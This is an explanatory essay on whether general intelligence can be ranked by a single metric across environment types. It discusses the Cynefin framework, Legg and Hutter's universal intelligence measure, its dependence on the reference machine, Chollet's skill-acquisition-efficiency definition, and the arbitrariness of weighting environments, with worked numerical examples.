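# Whether general intelligence can be measured by one metric across environment types

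## What the question asks, and the four kinds of environment

General intelligence is the ability to do well at many different kinds of task. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people for more than a century, and AI researchers now try to measure it in machines. Both usually want a scalar metric, which gives each agent one number and so ranks all agents in a single order. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a firm or a program, and its environment is whatever it acts in and gets observations and results from. It is an open question whether one such number can mean the same thing in environments as different as the ones people deal with.

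A clerk adds a column of figures by carefully following a known rule. A mechanic traces a knock in an engine by working out what is wrong before he replaces a part. A trader sets prices by trying things and watching, in a market where her rivals reset their prices whenever she changes hers. A mayor who takes charge of a city an hour after a disaster gives orders before anybody understands what has happened. People call someone smart for doing any of these jobs well, but each is done in a different way. If one ability lies behind all four, a ranking of agents on that ability would hold in each job. Otherwise, the ranking depends on which jobs count and for how much, and "more generally intelligent" has several meanings.

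### The Cynefin framework

A common vocabulary for these four kinds of setting comes from management. Dave Snowden began work on the Cynefin framework in 1999 at IBM Global Services, to help the company manage its intellectual capital. Cynefin, pronounced kuh-NEV-in, is Welsh for habitat. Kurtz and Snowden (2003) described the framework in detail in the *IBM Systems Journal* and called its domains known, knowable, complex and chaotic. Snowden and Boone (2007), in *A Leader's Framework for Decision Making*, renamed the known domain "simple" and the knowable one "complicated". Snowden now calls the simple domain "clear".

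Snowden and Boone sort situations by the relation between cause and effect. In a simple situation, this relation is stable and anybody can see it. In their loan-processing example, a borrower pays less than he owes. The clerk notices, checks the loan documents for how to treat a partial payment, and either refuses the money or applies it as the documents specify. They call this sequence "sense, categorise, respond".

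In a complicated situation, the relation between cause and effect is just as firm, but it takes expertise to find. A motorist who hears the engine knocking knows that something is wrong, but may need a mechanic to find out what. The advice is to sense, analyse and respond. There may be several good answers, as when a team looking for oil finds more than one place worth drilling.

In the complex domain, people can explain changes only in retrospect, so analysis in advance doesn't work. Snowden and Boone compare a Ferrari, which an expert can take apart and put back together without changing it, with the Brazilian rainforest, where a species dies out or a farming project diverts a river and everything else shifts in response. They therefore advise people to probe, sense and respond, which means running small experiments that can fail safely, seeing what patterns form, and building on the good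 ones. In one of their examples, YouTube's founders could not have predicted how people would use streaming video, but once users began airing political views on the site, the company sponsored a debate for presidential candidates with video feeds from it.

In a chaotic situation, causes and effects shift so constantly that there is no pattern to manage by. Snowden and Boone give the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example. A leader has to act first to establish some order, then sense where things are stable and where they are not, and then respond in a way that turns the chaotic situation into a complex one.

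The framework has a fifth domain, disorder (Snowden later renamed it confusion), for people who cannot tell which of the four they are in. They can get out of it by breaking the situation into parts and assigning each part to one of the four. Real events often need to be divided this way. Snowden and Boone open with Walter Gasior, a deputy police chief in Palatine, Illinois, who in January 1993 had to deal with the murder of seven people in a restaurant. He faced grieving families, a frightened town and many reporters while keeping his department's routine work going. He was working in several domains at once, so even a single task need not belong wholly to one class.

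The framework has a different right response for each domain, but this does not rule out a single measure of intelligence, because recognising a situation and switching style to suit it could well be one general ability. Snowden and Boone say some leaders do worse after a crisis because they cannot make this switch. Their example is Rudy Giuliani, then mayor of New York, who was highly effective after the September 11 attacks because he issued directives and took charge, but was criticised for the same top-down style in the ordinary work of being mayor. They also placed retail marketers in military research environments for two weeks. The marketers found little difference between spotting customers about to leave and anticipating incoming missiles, because both meant picking small signals out of large volumes of data. Snowden and Boone say the marketers afterwards kept far more of their high-volume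 business, but mention no comparison group. Both accounts are anecdotes from consultants, and neither can settle whether ability carries over from one kind of environment to another.

### A management aid, and its critics

Snowden has always presented Cynefin as a way to make sense of situations. It is not a theory tested against rivals, and Snowden and Boone support it with cases and their own practice. French (2012), a statistician at Warwick, also treats it as a way to make sense of situations in *Cynefin, Statistics and Decision Analysis*, and finds it valuable for recognising which analytic and modelling methods are likely to help in a given context.

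Joseph Firestone and Mark McElroy, who write on knowledge management, found the Cynefin framework confusing, lacking a rigorous foundation, and too limited in the contexts it covers. Others have complained that words like "known" and "categorise" are ambiguous. In *Thoughts On the Cynefin Framework*, Emiliani disputes its assumptions about leaders' situations. He adds a "Closed" domain for the effects of institutional power and wants separate frameworks for leaders and workers, because the two groups face different realities.

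The class of a situation can depend on who is in it, and this is the feature that matters most for measurement. Emiliani's point about leaders and workers touches on it. The motorist and the mechanic are looking at the same engine, but its class can differ for each of them. Snowden's favourite example is traffic in Mumbai, which visitors call chaotic. In *The chaos word* (2024), a post for The Cynefin Company, the consultancy he founded after leaving IBM, he explains that the traffic is tightly connected, and that vehicles adjust around a pedestrian who crosses in a straight line. On Snowden's view, the visitor has got the class wrong. That may be so, but a visitor who cannot see the pattern cannot use it, so he is in much the same position as if there were none.

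Programming offers an example of this dependence. Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, argues that an AI system writing code from a vague request faces a complex problem, and that a precise specification turns it into a complicated one. He uses "specification" to mean a set of executable checks on what the program must do under given conditions. In one of his experiments, Claude, Anthropic's model, reviewed five short functions, five times each. Each function contained a planted error that counted as an error only under the conventions of a particular trade. Claude caught three of the errors every time and a fourth four times out of five. It never caught the fifth, in which a function interpolated interest rates in a straight line where bond markets use a logarithmic method. Checks that Zietsman had written beforehand caught all five. He calls the results directional because he wrote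 the checks knowing where the errors were.

The interpolation error is also an odd example of complexity. Nothing in it adapts or shifts, and a bond specialist would have spotted it, so the problem is complicated rather than complex by Snowden and Boone's definition. The specification supplied knowledge that the reviewer lacked. The experiment is therefore weak support for Zietsman's claim about moving from complex to complicated, but it illustrates well how much a problem's apparent class depends on what the agent already knows. Anyone comparing agents "on complex tasks" has to specify for whom the tasks are complex.

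### The four classes in terms of agent, action and result

Described without management language, the four kinds of environment differ in how an agent's action relates to its result and in whether the agent can learn that relation in time to use it.

| Environment | How action relates to result | Advised response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | The link is stable and plain to anyone | Sense, categorise, respond |
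| Complicated | The link is stable, and an expert can find it by analysis before acting | Sense, analyse, respond |
| Complex | The parts adapt to each other and to the agent, so the link is clear only in hindsight | Probe, sense, respond |
| Chaotic | There is no link that the agent can use | Act, sense, respond |

The bottom row is different in kind because no usable link exists between what an agent does and what follows. A good result there is luck, and the only way to use skill is to change the environment into one where such a link exists. Snowden and Boone give leaders essentially this advice.

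Engineers have tried to define the classes more exactly. *Hyper Space Exploration* (Palm 2018) describes simple problems as having a few linear cause-and-effect relations. Complicated problems have many relations or non-linear ones, but thorough analysis can still predict their behaviour. Complex problems have a structure that changes as they run, or relations that nobody can fully predict beforehand. In chaotic problems, the structure or the relations are mostly unknown. These definitions are tidier than the originals but have the same ambiguity, because they depend partly on the system itself and partly on what the engineer knows about it.

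### Two meanings of chaos

Snowden's "chaotic" means nearly the opposite of "chaotic" in mathematics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008), mathematical chaos occurs in deterministic, non-linear systems whose behaviour never settles into a repeating cycle and in which tiny differences at the start grow very large. Deterministic means that a given state always leads to the same sequence of later states. A standard example is the logistic map, a rule that takes a number *x* between zero and one and replaces it with α*x*(1 − *x*), where α is a fixed setting between one and four. With α at 4 and a start at 0.3, the rule gives 0.84, then 0.5376, then about 0.9943, and so on without any visible order. Each number fully determines the next, so everyone who starts from exactly 0.3 gets the same sequence, but someone who knows the starting point only approximately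 can't predict the sequence far ahead.

In Snowden's chaotic domain, the link itself is missing. *The chaos word* describes chaos as a state with no effective constraints, and so a type of randomness, and separately quotes the Oxford English Dictionary's definition of the mathematical term. Snowden makes the same distinction in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 11*, where he says his work rests on complexity theory, "which is different from deterministic chaos".

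His usage is not entirely consistent, however. In the same 2024 post he says that part of his framework approximates "what is known as deterministic chaos", but the case he has in mind is a crowd of people who each guess at something, such as the number of jelly beans in a jar, without talking to one another. Their guesses form a bell curve, which makes the average informative. Averaging guesses is useful, but it has little to do with the logistic map.

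Mathematical chaos therefore has no fixed place among the four classes. The weather an hour from now is a complicated problem for a forecaster with a good model, but she can't predict the weather on a particular afternoon months away, though the physics is the same. Snowden's provisional answer is that the mathematical kinds of chaos do map onto Cynefin, but that how they map needs work. In an interview, Flux Trends' *The Cynefin Framework with Dave Snowden*, he called chaos in his own sense "quite rare in human systems" and said that what people take for chaos is normally an extreme form of the complex.

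### Snowden's company on AI

*Where Machines Work Best and Why Humans Remain Indispensable* (The Cynefin Company, 2026) is the fullest published account of AI in terms of the domains. It is a newsletter signed by the team at Snowden's firm, not by Snowden himself. It assigns the clear (that is, simple) domain to machines, which are fast and consistent and do not get tired, while people write the rules and watch for drift. In the complicated domain, machines process data and find correlations, but humans make the decisions, because machines "do not understand context, trade-offs, or consequences". In the complex domain, machines may help detect patterns after people have run experiments, and in the chaotic domain they may do some monitoring later on. The newsletter leaves it entirely to humans to decide which domain they are in.

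Snowden's own remarks are consistent with this. Gurteen (2026), in *Gurteen Knowledge Letter*, recommends Snowden's video *AI Can Assist Our Thinking But It Shouldn't Replace Our Judgement*. An undated post on The Cynefin Company's blog describes abduction, a kind of reasoning close to intuition, as insight without training data and apparently unique to humans. The post rejects the term "artificial intelligence" for what algorithms do.

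The newsletter offers no experiments and ends with an invitation to a two-day course in Dublin. It also mixes a view about responsibility, that a human should hold authority and answer for the outcome in an emergency, with a claim about ability, that machines cannot weigh trade-offs in complicated problems. Test scores are relevant only to the second, which they could disprove. Writers on Cynefin have also disagreed about which domains AI can handle. The journalist Thomas Stewart, explaining the framework in 2002, wrote that AI copes well in the complicated domain, and gave the chess computer Deep Blue as his example.

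### Well defined, measurable, useful

People who argue about whether a single metric can measure intelligence often conflate three claims, each of which could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that the ordering is well defined, meaning that there is a fact about which of two agents is more generally intelligent. Agents can always be ordered somehow, even alphabetically, so the claim has to be that some particular ordering follows from what "general intelligence" means. The best-known proposal is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's, which scores an agent by its weighted performance over all computable environments.

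Palm compares layouts for electric cars on two targets, the time from standstill to 50 km/h and the energy used over 100 km. For most of the layouts, some other layout is better on both targets, so an engineer can reject them without deciding how much either target matters. Among the rest, quicker cars always use more energy, so choosing the best one requires deciding how much energy a second saved is worth. The same is true of agents. If one agent does at least as well as another in every environment and better in at least one, it dominates the other, and any sensible metric will rank it higher. If each agent does better than the other in some environment, a scalar metric still ranks one higher or ranks them equal, and the result depends on how much weight each environment gets.

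A separate claim is that the ordering is measurable, meaning that a finite set of tests can recover it. The number of birds alive now is well defined, but nobody can count them. An ordering of agents over every possible environment could also be well defined but not measurable, since any actual test samples a few environments for a limited time.

The most important claim in practice is that the measure is useful, meaning that an agent's score predicts how well it will do in settings outside the test. A precise measure isn't necessarily useful in this sense. A stopwatch accurately measures how fast people finish a jigsaw, but their times may be poor predictors of who would run a shop well. A score can also predict performance well while people still disagree about how to define what it measures.

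People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and the general factor in human intelligence, *g*, is the common factor that statisticians extract from these correlations. It describes how a group of people differ on a set of tests. A strong *g* is good evidence that something about those people is measurable, and it may be useful for prediction, but it does not by itself define a ranking for other kinds of agents or for environments that the tests leave out.

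In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is named for. If complex settings call for different abilities, a test made up only of complicated problems could measure skill at those problems very reliably and still have poor construct validity as a test of general intelligence. Appelo makes this complaint about AI benchmarks in *AGI—Complex, Not Complicated*, arguing that they consist of intricate but static problems. He contrasts them with the street stalls where Dutch children sell biscuits and old toys every King's Day. The children have to guess what will sell, haggle, guard the cash and arrange toilet breaks. Appelo reckons that anyone from the age of six can do this, and he had not seen a benchmark that tested anything like it.

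Appelo's essay is undated, so his claim that no benchmark of this kind exists may be out of date. He explains the gap by saying that such problems have no optimum solution, yet his own test, that the machine should end the day with a modest profit, has a numerical result. An unpredictable environment can still produce a score at the end. His argument also depends on the empirical premise that skill at static problems does not carry over to shifting ones. If the agents that did best on puzzles also ran the best stalls, a puzzle test would be a fair guide to stall-keeping.

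## Defining intelligence as one number over all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's universal intelligence is an ambitious attempt to make the ordering of agents by intelligence well defined. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed each part of that definition mathematically, which gives every possible agent, whether a person, a fly or a program, a single number between 0 and 1.

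### Building the formula

An agent, written π, and an environment, written μ, take turns. In each cycle the environment sends an observation and a reward, and the agent replies with an action. The agent is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given their interaction so far. The environment is a rule that does the same for the next observation and reward. In Legg and Hutter's example, two coins are tossed in each cycle and the player guesses how many will land heads, keeping the coins if he is right. He should always guess one if the coins are fair, but a player who notices that they are biased will change his guess.

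The reward is a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how good the agent's situation is. It also sets the goal, so an environment that rewards checkmate tests how well the agent plays chess.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ. To define it, Legg and Hutter had to decide how to weigh early rewards against late ones. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, and another earns 0.2 per cycle for eighty cycles while it explores and 1.0 from then on. After 100 cycles the first leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 the second leads by 936 to 900. A discount rate would determine which agent scores higher, but someone would have to choose the rate. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so V never exceeds 1 and each environment determines how its rewards are spread over time.

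They also require the environment to be computable, meaning that a program can calculate its probabilities. The environment can still involve chance. For example, it is easy to write a program that gives heads and tails equal odds, even though nobody can write a short program for a particular run of coin tosses. E is the set of all environments that meet both conditions.

The set of environments E is infinite, so its members cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests already depend on this principle. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next.

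Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ on a chosen reference machine, which is an idealised general-purpose computer. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop prints it. A long irregular string usually has a high K because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. Each extra bit of program halves an environment's weight, so the weight is 2^(−K(μ)), and the whole measure is

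Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

An agent's universal intelligence, written Υ (the Greek capital upsilon), is its expected reward in each environment, multiplied by that environment's weight and added up across environments.

Suppose that there were only three environments, with these invented values:

| Environment | K | Weight | V for agent A | V for agent B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
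| Button | 3 | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Maze | 5 | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Market | 10 | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |

Agent A scores 0.8/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.106. Agent B scores 0.6/8 + 0.9/32 + 1/1,024, or about 0.104. A ranks higher although B does better in two of the three environments, and B's perfect result in the market adds less than 0.001 to its score.

Legg and Hutter checked that the formula puts some simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random comes near the bottom. The chess computer Deep Blue also scores very low, because it gets a lot of reward in one environment with a fairly long program and almost none elsewhere. A crude learner that records which action earned the most reward after each observation scores higher than both. One that also remembers the previous step does better still, since it can learn, for example, to alternate between two actions when that earns more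 reward. An agent that plans two steps ahead ranks above these. On a playground slide, it will give up a small reward for resting at the bottom to climb up and collect a larger one on the way down.

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI scores highest. It considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with what has happened so far, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can calculate K in general. Legg and Hutter did not know how high a human would score. They thought a person might not score far above some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses.

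### What the weights favour

An environment whose program is 100 bits longer than another's has less than a billionth of a billionth of its weight. But there are far more long programs than short ones, so together they still affect an agent's score. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) drew 200,000 random environments written in a tiny programming language. Almost 40% had programs of ten symbols or fewer, but a significant share had twenty or more, and Legg and Veness themselves couldn't understand many of the programs that reached thirty. An agent therefore can't get a top score from trivial environments alone.

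Program length does not correspond to the four kinds of environment that Snowden and Boone distinguish. A loan clerk's job is simple in their sense, because anyone can look up the rule, but a program for it has to contain the whole rulebook, which may be long. The logistic map takes one line of code and produces mathematical chaos. Two environments built on it can have programs of nearly the same length but differ greatly in how well an agent can do. One starts the map at exactly 0.3 and rewards correct forecasts, which is a complicated problem with a perfect solution. The other starts from a random point, shows the numbers rounded to three decimals and rewards correct forecasts twenty steps ahead, so no agent can do much better than guess.

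An environment that is chaotic in Snowden's sense can be simpler still. If a coin toss sets the reward whatever the agent does, the environment has a very short program and therefore a large weight. Every agent has the same expected reward there, so the environment raises all scores equally and doesn't affect the ranking. Legg and Hutter warn against confusing complexity with difficulty. They describe an environment with an intricate structure that always gives the maximum reward, so an agent that does nothing scores as well as any other.

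Snowden and Boone's complex settings contain many other parties who adapt, and E can include them. An environment's reply can depend on the entire history, so a program containing a rival trader who watches the agent and adjusts her prices counts as an environment. The longer the program the rival needs, the lower the environment's weight. A rival who always undercuts the agent's last price by a penny takes a few lines of code. A market of human traders would need a program long enough to imitate many people's reasoning, so its weight would be vanishingly small.

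AIXI, the top-ranked agent, is not computable, so no environment in E contains it as a rival and it is never tested against an equal. A single ranking also cannot show who beats whom. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who favours rock tends to lose to one who favours paper, who tends to lose to one who favours scissors, who tends to lose to the first. Υ would still rank the three in order or give them equal scores. The measure does include adapting agents, but it gives sophisticated ones very little weight. Because people spend much of their lives dealing with other people, these weights are a poor guide to how an agent would do among them.

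### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, seems to rule out any measure of this kind. It concerns optimisation algorithms, which search for the best among many candidate solutions. Any two such algorithms do equally well on average over all possible problems, if each problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter mention critics, including Edmonds, who concluded that universal intelligence is impossible.

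In a small prediction problem, an agent sees the first two digits of a three-digit binary sequence and predicts the third. There are eight possible sequences. An agent that always predicts that the third digit will repeat the second is right for four of them, and so is an agent that always predicts that it will differ. Any other rule also gets four right, because each pair of first digits is followed by 0 in one sequence and 1 in another. If all eight sequences have equal weight, learning from the earlier digits therefore can't improve an agent's score.

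Now suppose 000 and 111 have a weight of 1/4 each, because they have the simplest pattern, and the other six sequences have 1/12 each. The agent that predicts a repeat is right with probability 2/3, and the other agent with probability 1/3. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to universal intelligence for this reason: it requires a uniform average, and they do not use one. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, adds that the tasks that matter in practice arise in a universe with particular physical laws and are nothing like a uniform sample of all possible problems.

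Avoiding the theorem's result requires only unequal weights, though, and many other sets of weights would also work. If 010 and 101 had the large weights, the agent that predicts a change would score higher. The theorem therefore allows a ranking of agents but does not show that simplicity is the right basis for it, which is a separate philosophical dispute.

### The choice of reference machine

Weighting environments by simplicity still requires choosing a machine, because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. A pattern that takes one instruction on one machine may take fifty on another. Any general-purpose machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes K by no more than the length of that program. This change matters little when measuring the complexity of a very long string, but it can matter a great deal in Υ, where ten bits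 change a weight by a factor of about a thousand. If a different machine gave the button environment a K of 5 and the maze a K of 3, agent A would score 0.05 and agent B about 0.132, reversing their order.

Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the ranking of agents can change with the machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents if both machines are simple. They also found that the order of their crude learners was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine. They offered no proof that the effect is small.

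Hutter himself later helped to show that the choice of reference machine can give a useless agent a high score. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use a slightly different version of the measure, with discounted rewards, and call their results "entirely negative". In their main construction, they take any computable rule for choosing actions, such as "do nothing", and define an environment that behaves normally until the agent first departs from the rule, then gives zero reward for ever. They then choose a reference machine that gives this environment nearly all of the weight. On that machine, an agent that does nothing scores as close to the maximum as one likes.

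AIXI can do equally badly. Leike and Hutter define an environment that gives no reward ever again if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and full reward if it is any other. With 99% of the weight on this environment, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while agents that start with a different action score 0.99 or more. AIXI can also fail because of its own reference machine, which it uses to decide which environments are likely. With a bad one, it expects such a heavy penalty for breaking some useless rule that it keeps following the rule, and its score on the original scale is close to the lowest possible. If agents have a fixed lifetime, there is a reference machine that gives them all exactly the same score, because it scrambles their actions with random digits before they take effect.

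Leike and Hutter also show that ranking one agent above another only when it dominates the other does not remove the need for weights, because no agent dominates any other over all computable environments. Whenever two agents behave differently in a way that affects reward, some computable environment rewards the first forever and gives the second nothing from the point where they diverge. The environments in the proof are quite simple finite-state machines, so restricting the test to a smaller class of environments need not help.

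This doesn't strictly contradict Legg and Hutter's expectation, which was about simple and natural machines, and Leike and Hutter themselves say that the machines in their proofs should count as unnatural. But nobody has a satisfactory definition of "natural". Markus Müller tried to find one by asking which machines other machines can most easily imitate, and proved that the calculation has no stable answer. Another idea is to accept only machines with short translations to and from some standard machine, but then somebody has to choose the standard. Short translations also give weak protection, because Leike and Hutter's construction can bring a do-nothing agent within about a thousandth of the maximum with a machine that needs only about ten extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

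Υ therefore gives a well-defined ordering of agents once someone has chosen a reference machine. That choice determines how much each environment counts, as the choice of weights does in an ordinary test, but less visibly.

### A computable approximation

Legg and Veness tested what happens with one reasonable machine, replacing the infinite sum with a random sample of programs. Picking each program's symbols at random produces short programs more often than long ones, in roughly the right proportions, so nobody has to calculate K. The agent's score, which they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ), is its average reward over the sampled programs.

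Legg and Veness used BF as their reference machine. BF is a programming language with eight symbols, which move a pointer along a tape, change the number in a cell, read, write and loop. They added a ninth symbol that writes a random number. In each cycle, the agent's latest actions go onto an input tape, the program runs, and the first number it writes is the reward, rescaled to between −100 and 100. Some programs never stop, so they discarded any that took more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. They also ran each program twice, once with the signs of its rewards flipped, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

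Legg and Veness tested six agents, five that learn from reward and one that acts at random. Freq tracks the average reward of each action and ignores what it observes. Q(0) and Q(λ) are standard learning algorithms that estimate the long-run value of each action in each situation, and HLQ(λ) is a variant that adjusts its own learning rate. MC-AIXI is a runnable approximation to AIXI that builds a model of its environment and plans by simulating possible futures. After 100,000 cycles per environment, the ranking from worst to best was Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ) and MC-AIXI, as Legg and Veness had expected.

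MC-AIXI dropped in the ranking on shorter runs, while the other agents kept their order. Its elaborate model takes a long time to learn, and Legg and Veness could not modify it to score as well in less time. This result qualifies Legg and Hutter's argument that an agent with a longer memory does better in general because it can learn everything a simpler agent can. The agent with the longer memory may need much more experience to do so. Test length is therefore another choice that can change which agent ranks first.

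Legg and Veness got qualitatively the same results after varying the number of symbols on the tape between 2 and 20 and swapping the order of reward and observation. But they tested only variations on a single machine, BF, and they describe their evidence as one data point, somewhat more encouraging because BF was the first machine they tried. They say that a machine resembling Lisp, a language designed around lists, would favour agents that are good with lists. A machine that contained three-dimensional space and elementary physics would make the test more like real life, they add, but would take much more work to build.

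The experiment shows that one can compute something like Υ and get sensible scores for a family of fairly similar learners. It is much weaker evidence that the scores measure general intelligence, since the main check was that they agreed with what the testers already believed. Legg and Veness mention a related test by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did no better than a basic Q-learning program in small artificial environments with random transitions. Legg and Veness suspect that random patterns suit algorithms better than humans. That is plausible, and it would mean that a test free of human bias can still favour one kind of agent.

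### Chollet's alternative: how efficiently an agent learns

François Chollet raises a more basic objection than the choice of weights. Legg and Hutter score how well an agent performs, and Chollet argues that developers can raise performance without making the system better at generalising. They can build knowledge of the task into the system, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or supply vast amounts of practice. His extreme case is a table that stores situations with good responses and looks up the nearest match for each new situation. With unlimited examples, such a table can master any video game, though it hardly generalises at all.

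Legg and Hutter would call a gigantic table of ready-made answers intelligent if it earned a high Υ, because it would work well in a huge range of environments and they don't care how. Chollet wants to avoid this consequence. Legg and Hutter's measure does give higher scores to agents that learn quickly from what happens during the test, but it doesn't deduct anything for what an agent knew at the start.

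Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a scope of tasks, given its priors (what it has built in), its experience and how hard it is to generalise from one to the other. Leaving out some notation, the contribution of each task to the score is

value × skill × expected [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)],

and the system's intelligence is the average over all tasks in the scope. "Skill" is the level that counts as solving the task, and "value" is how much the assessor cares about solving it. The expectation runs over the different courses of training that the system might receive. Courses that don't get it to the required level contribute nothing, which penalises a system that learns only some of the time.

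Chollet measures the three quantities in the brackets as shares of the information in the shortest program that solves the task. Priors are the share the system has before training. Experience is the relevant, new information it receives during training, so repetition of what it already knows does not count. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution still missing once you have the starting system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. He illustrates this with labelled points on a line. Suppose training shows −0.75 as false and 0.15 as true. The shortest rule that fits is "true if above zero", but it fails on the next point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearer one gets it right.

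Suppose two systems both solve a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors worth 0.1. If the first needs experience worth 0.2 and the second needs 0.5, their ratios are 2 and 1. The first scores twice as high on that task, even though both end up equally skilled.

Chollet also rejects one absolute scale for all minds. He compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who run well tend to swim and throw well too, so a statistician would find a general factor of fitness, yet the fittest person alive could not survive on Venus or in most of the ocean. He thinks human thought is specialised in the same way. People are very good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest rules a computer can follow. He concludes that a measure of general intelligence has to start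 from a stated range of tasks, and that the human range is the only one anyone can assess meaningfully at present. He argues that a fair test should therefore assume only the knowledge people are born with, which he lists, following developmental psychologists, as basic ideas about objects, agents with goals, small numbers and geometry.

Chollet's definition leaves the assessor to decide which tasks are in scope, how much each is worth and what level of skill is enough. He calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective" and does not claim that his definition is the only valid one. All his quantities also still depend on the choice of reference machine, because they are defined using the lengths of shortest programs. No program can calculate those lengths in general, so this formula too can guide the design of tests but cannot itself serve as one.

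Later writers have questioned both the idea and its use. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the whole everyday notion reduces to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) suggests that Chollet's test, a set of abstract grid puzzles that grew into the ARC-AGI benchmarks, may measure aptitude for that class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes to extend the measure beyond artificial tasks by dividing the skill gained by the total data, energy, development and time used, then multiplying the result by how well the system sustains itself meanwhile. This includes an important feature of living things, but someone has to decide how to weigh energy against time and the other resources.

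The two formulas also treat easy tasks in opposite ways. If the shortest program that fits an agent's training already solves the task, generalisation difficulty is zero, and the task adds nothing to the agent's score on Chollet's measure. A clerk who has practised every case he will ever handle therefore gets no credit for his results. On Legg and Hutter's measure, his results count in full, and they carry more weight the shorter the program that describes his job.

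## Whether the weights on different environments can be anything but arbitrary

Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's both need somebody to decide how much each environment or task counts. That decision changes the ranking of some agents and not others. Suppose that three invented agents have these average scores, out of 1, in the four kinds of environment:

| Agent | Simple | Complicated | Complex | Chaotic |
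| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.1 |

With equal weights, A averages 0.55 and B averages 0.525, so A ranks higher. If complex settings count double, B leads 0.54 to 0.50. B overtakes A once complex settings count more than a third more than each of the others. A bank's back office and its trading floor could each choose sensible weights and disagree about whether A or B is smarter.

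Besides the weights, the result depends on how testers combine the scores and divide the environments into categories. A tester who thinks a bad weakness should count heavily might multiply the four scores instead of averaging them. B then wins by 0.0288 to 0.0243, although every environment counts equally. Another tester might count how many kinds of environment each agent wins, which puts A ahead two to one, with a tie in the chaotic settings. But if that tester splits complex settings into markets, politics and fisheries, and B leads in all three, B wins three to two. Dividing a category more finely gives it more weight, even if nobody intended that.

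### Ranking agents without agreed weights

Agent C matches or beats both A and B in every environment, so it dominates them and comes first under any set of positive weights. It also comes first if the tester multiplies the scores. Dominance gives only a partial order, meaning that some pairs of agents may be left unranked. Here it places C above A and B, but A and B can't be ranked against each other until someone supplies weights.

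Leike and Hutter showed that no agent dominates another over all computable environments. Even on a short list of environments, one exception is enough to break strict dominance, and averages can hide exceptions. For example, C's 0.65 in complex settings might include a type of negotiation that B handles better.

A looser condition, which one could call near-dominance, is more useful in practice. An agent D that scored 0.95, 0.9, 0.55 and 0.1 wouldn't dominate B, because B is slightly better in complex settings. But B would overtake D only if complex settings counted more than nine times as much as simple and complicated ones. People who disagree about the weights by a factor of two or three would all rank D above B. A tester could state a range of reasonable weights and report only the comparisons that hold across the whole range.

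### Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against a single scale

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, give the fullest recent argument that any single scale is arbitrary. They accept that general intelligence is real, and take it to mean using information to reach many kinds of goals in many kinds of settings. But they reject the "linear model", in which AI advances along one scale from narrow systems through human level to superintelligence.

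The argument starts from the great variety of possible goals and environments, which nobody disputes, but some of its examples prove less than they suggest. Two are that interstellar space or the deep sea would quickly defeat almost all our plans, and that people can't detect electric fields in water. These are mostly limits of human bodies and senses, whereas the definition is about using information.

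Chilson and Schwitzgebel next argue that there is no definitive way to sort these goals and environments into types and weight them. They say that whatever score one plausible model of general intelligence produces, another about as plausible will produce a very different one. This is true of A and B. For C, a different model would change the number but not the ranking, as long as it rewards doing better in each setting. So it follows from the premise that the number and the order of some pairs are arbitrary, but not that every ranking is. They almost concede this when they say that chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness", a ranking that holds despite disagreement about weights.

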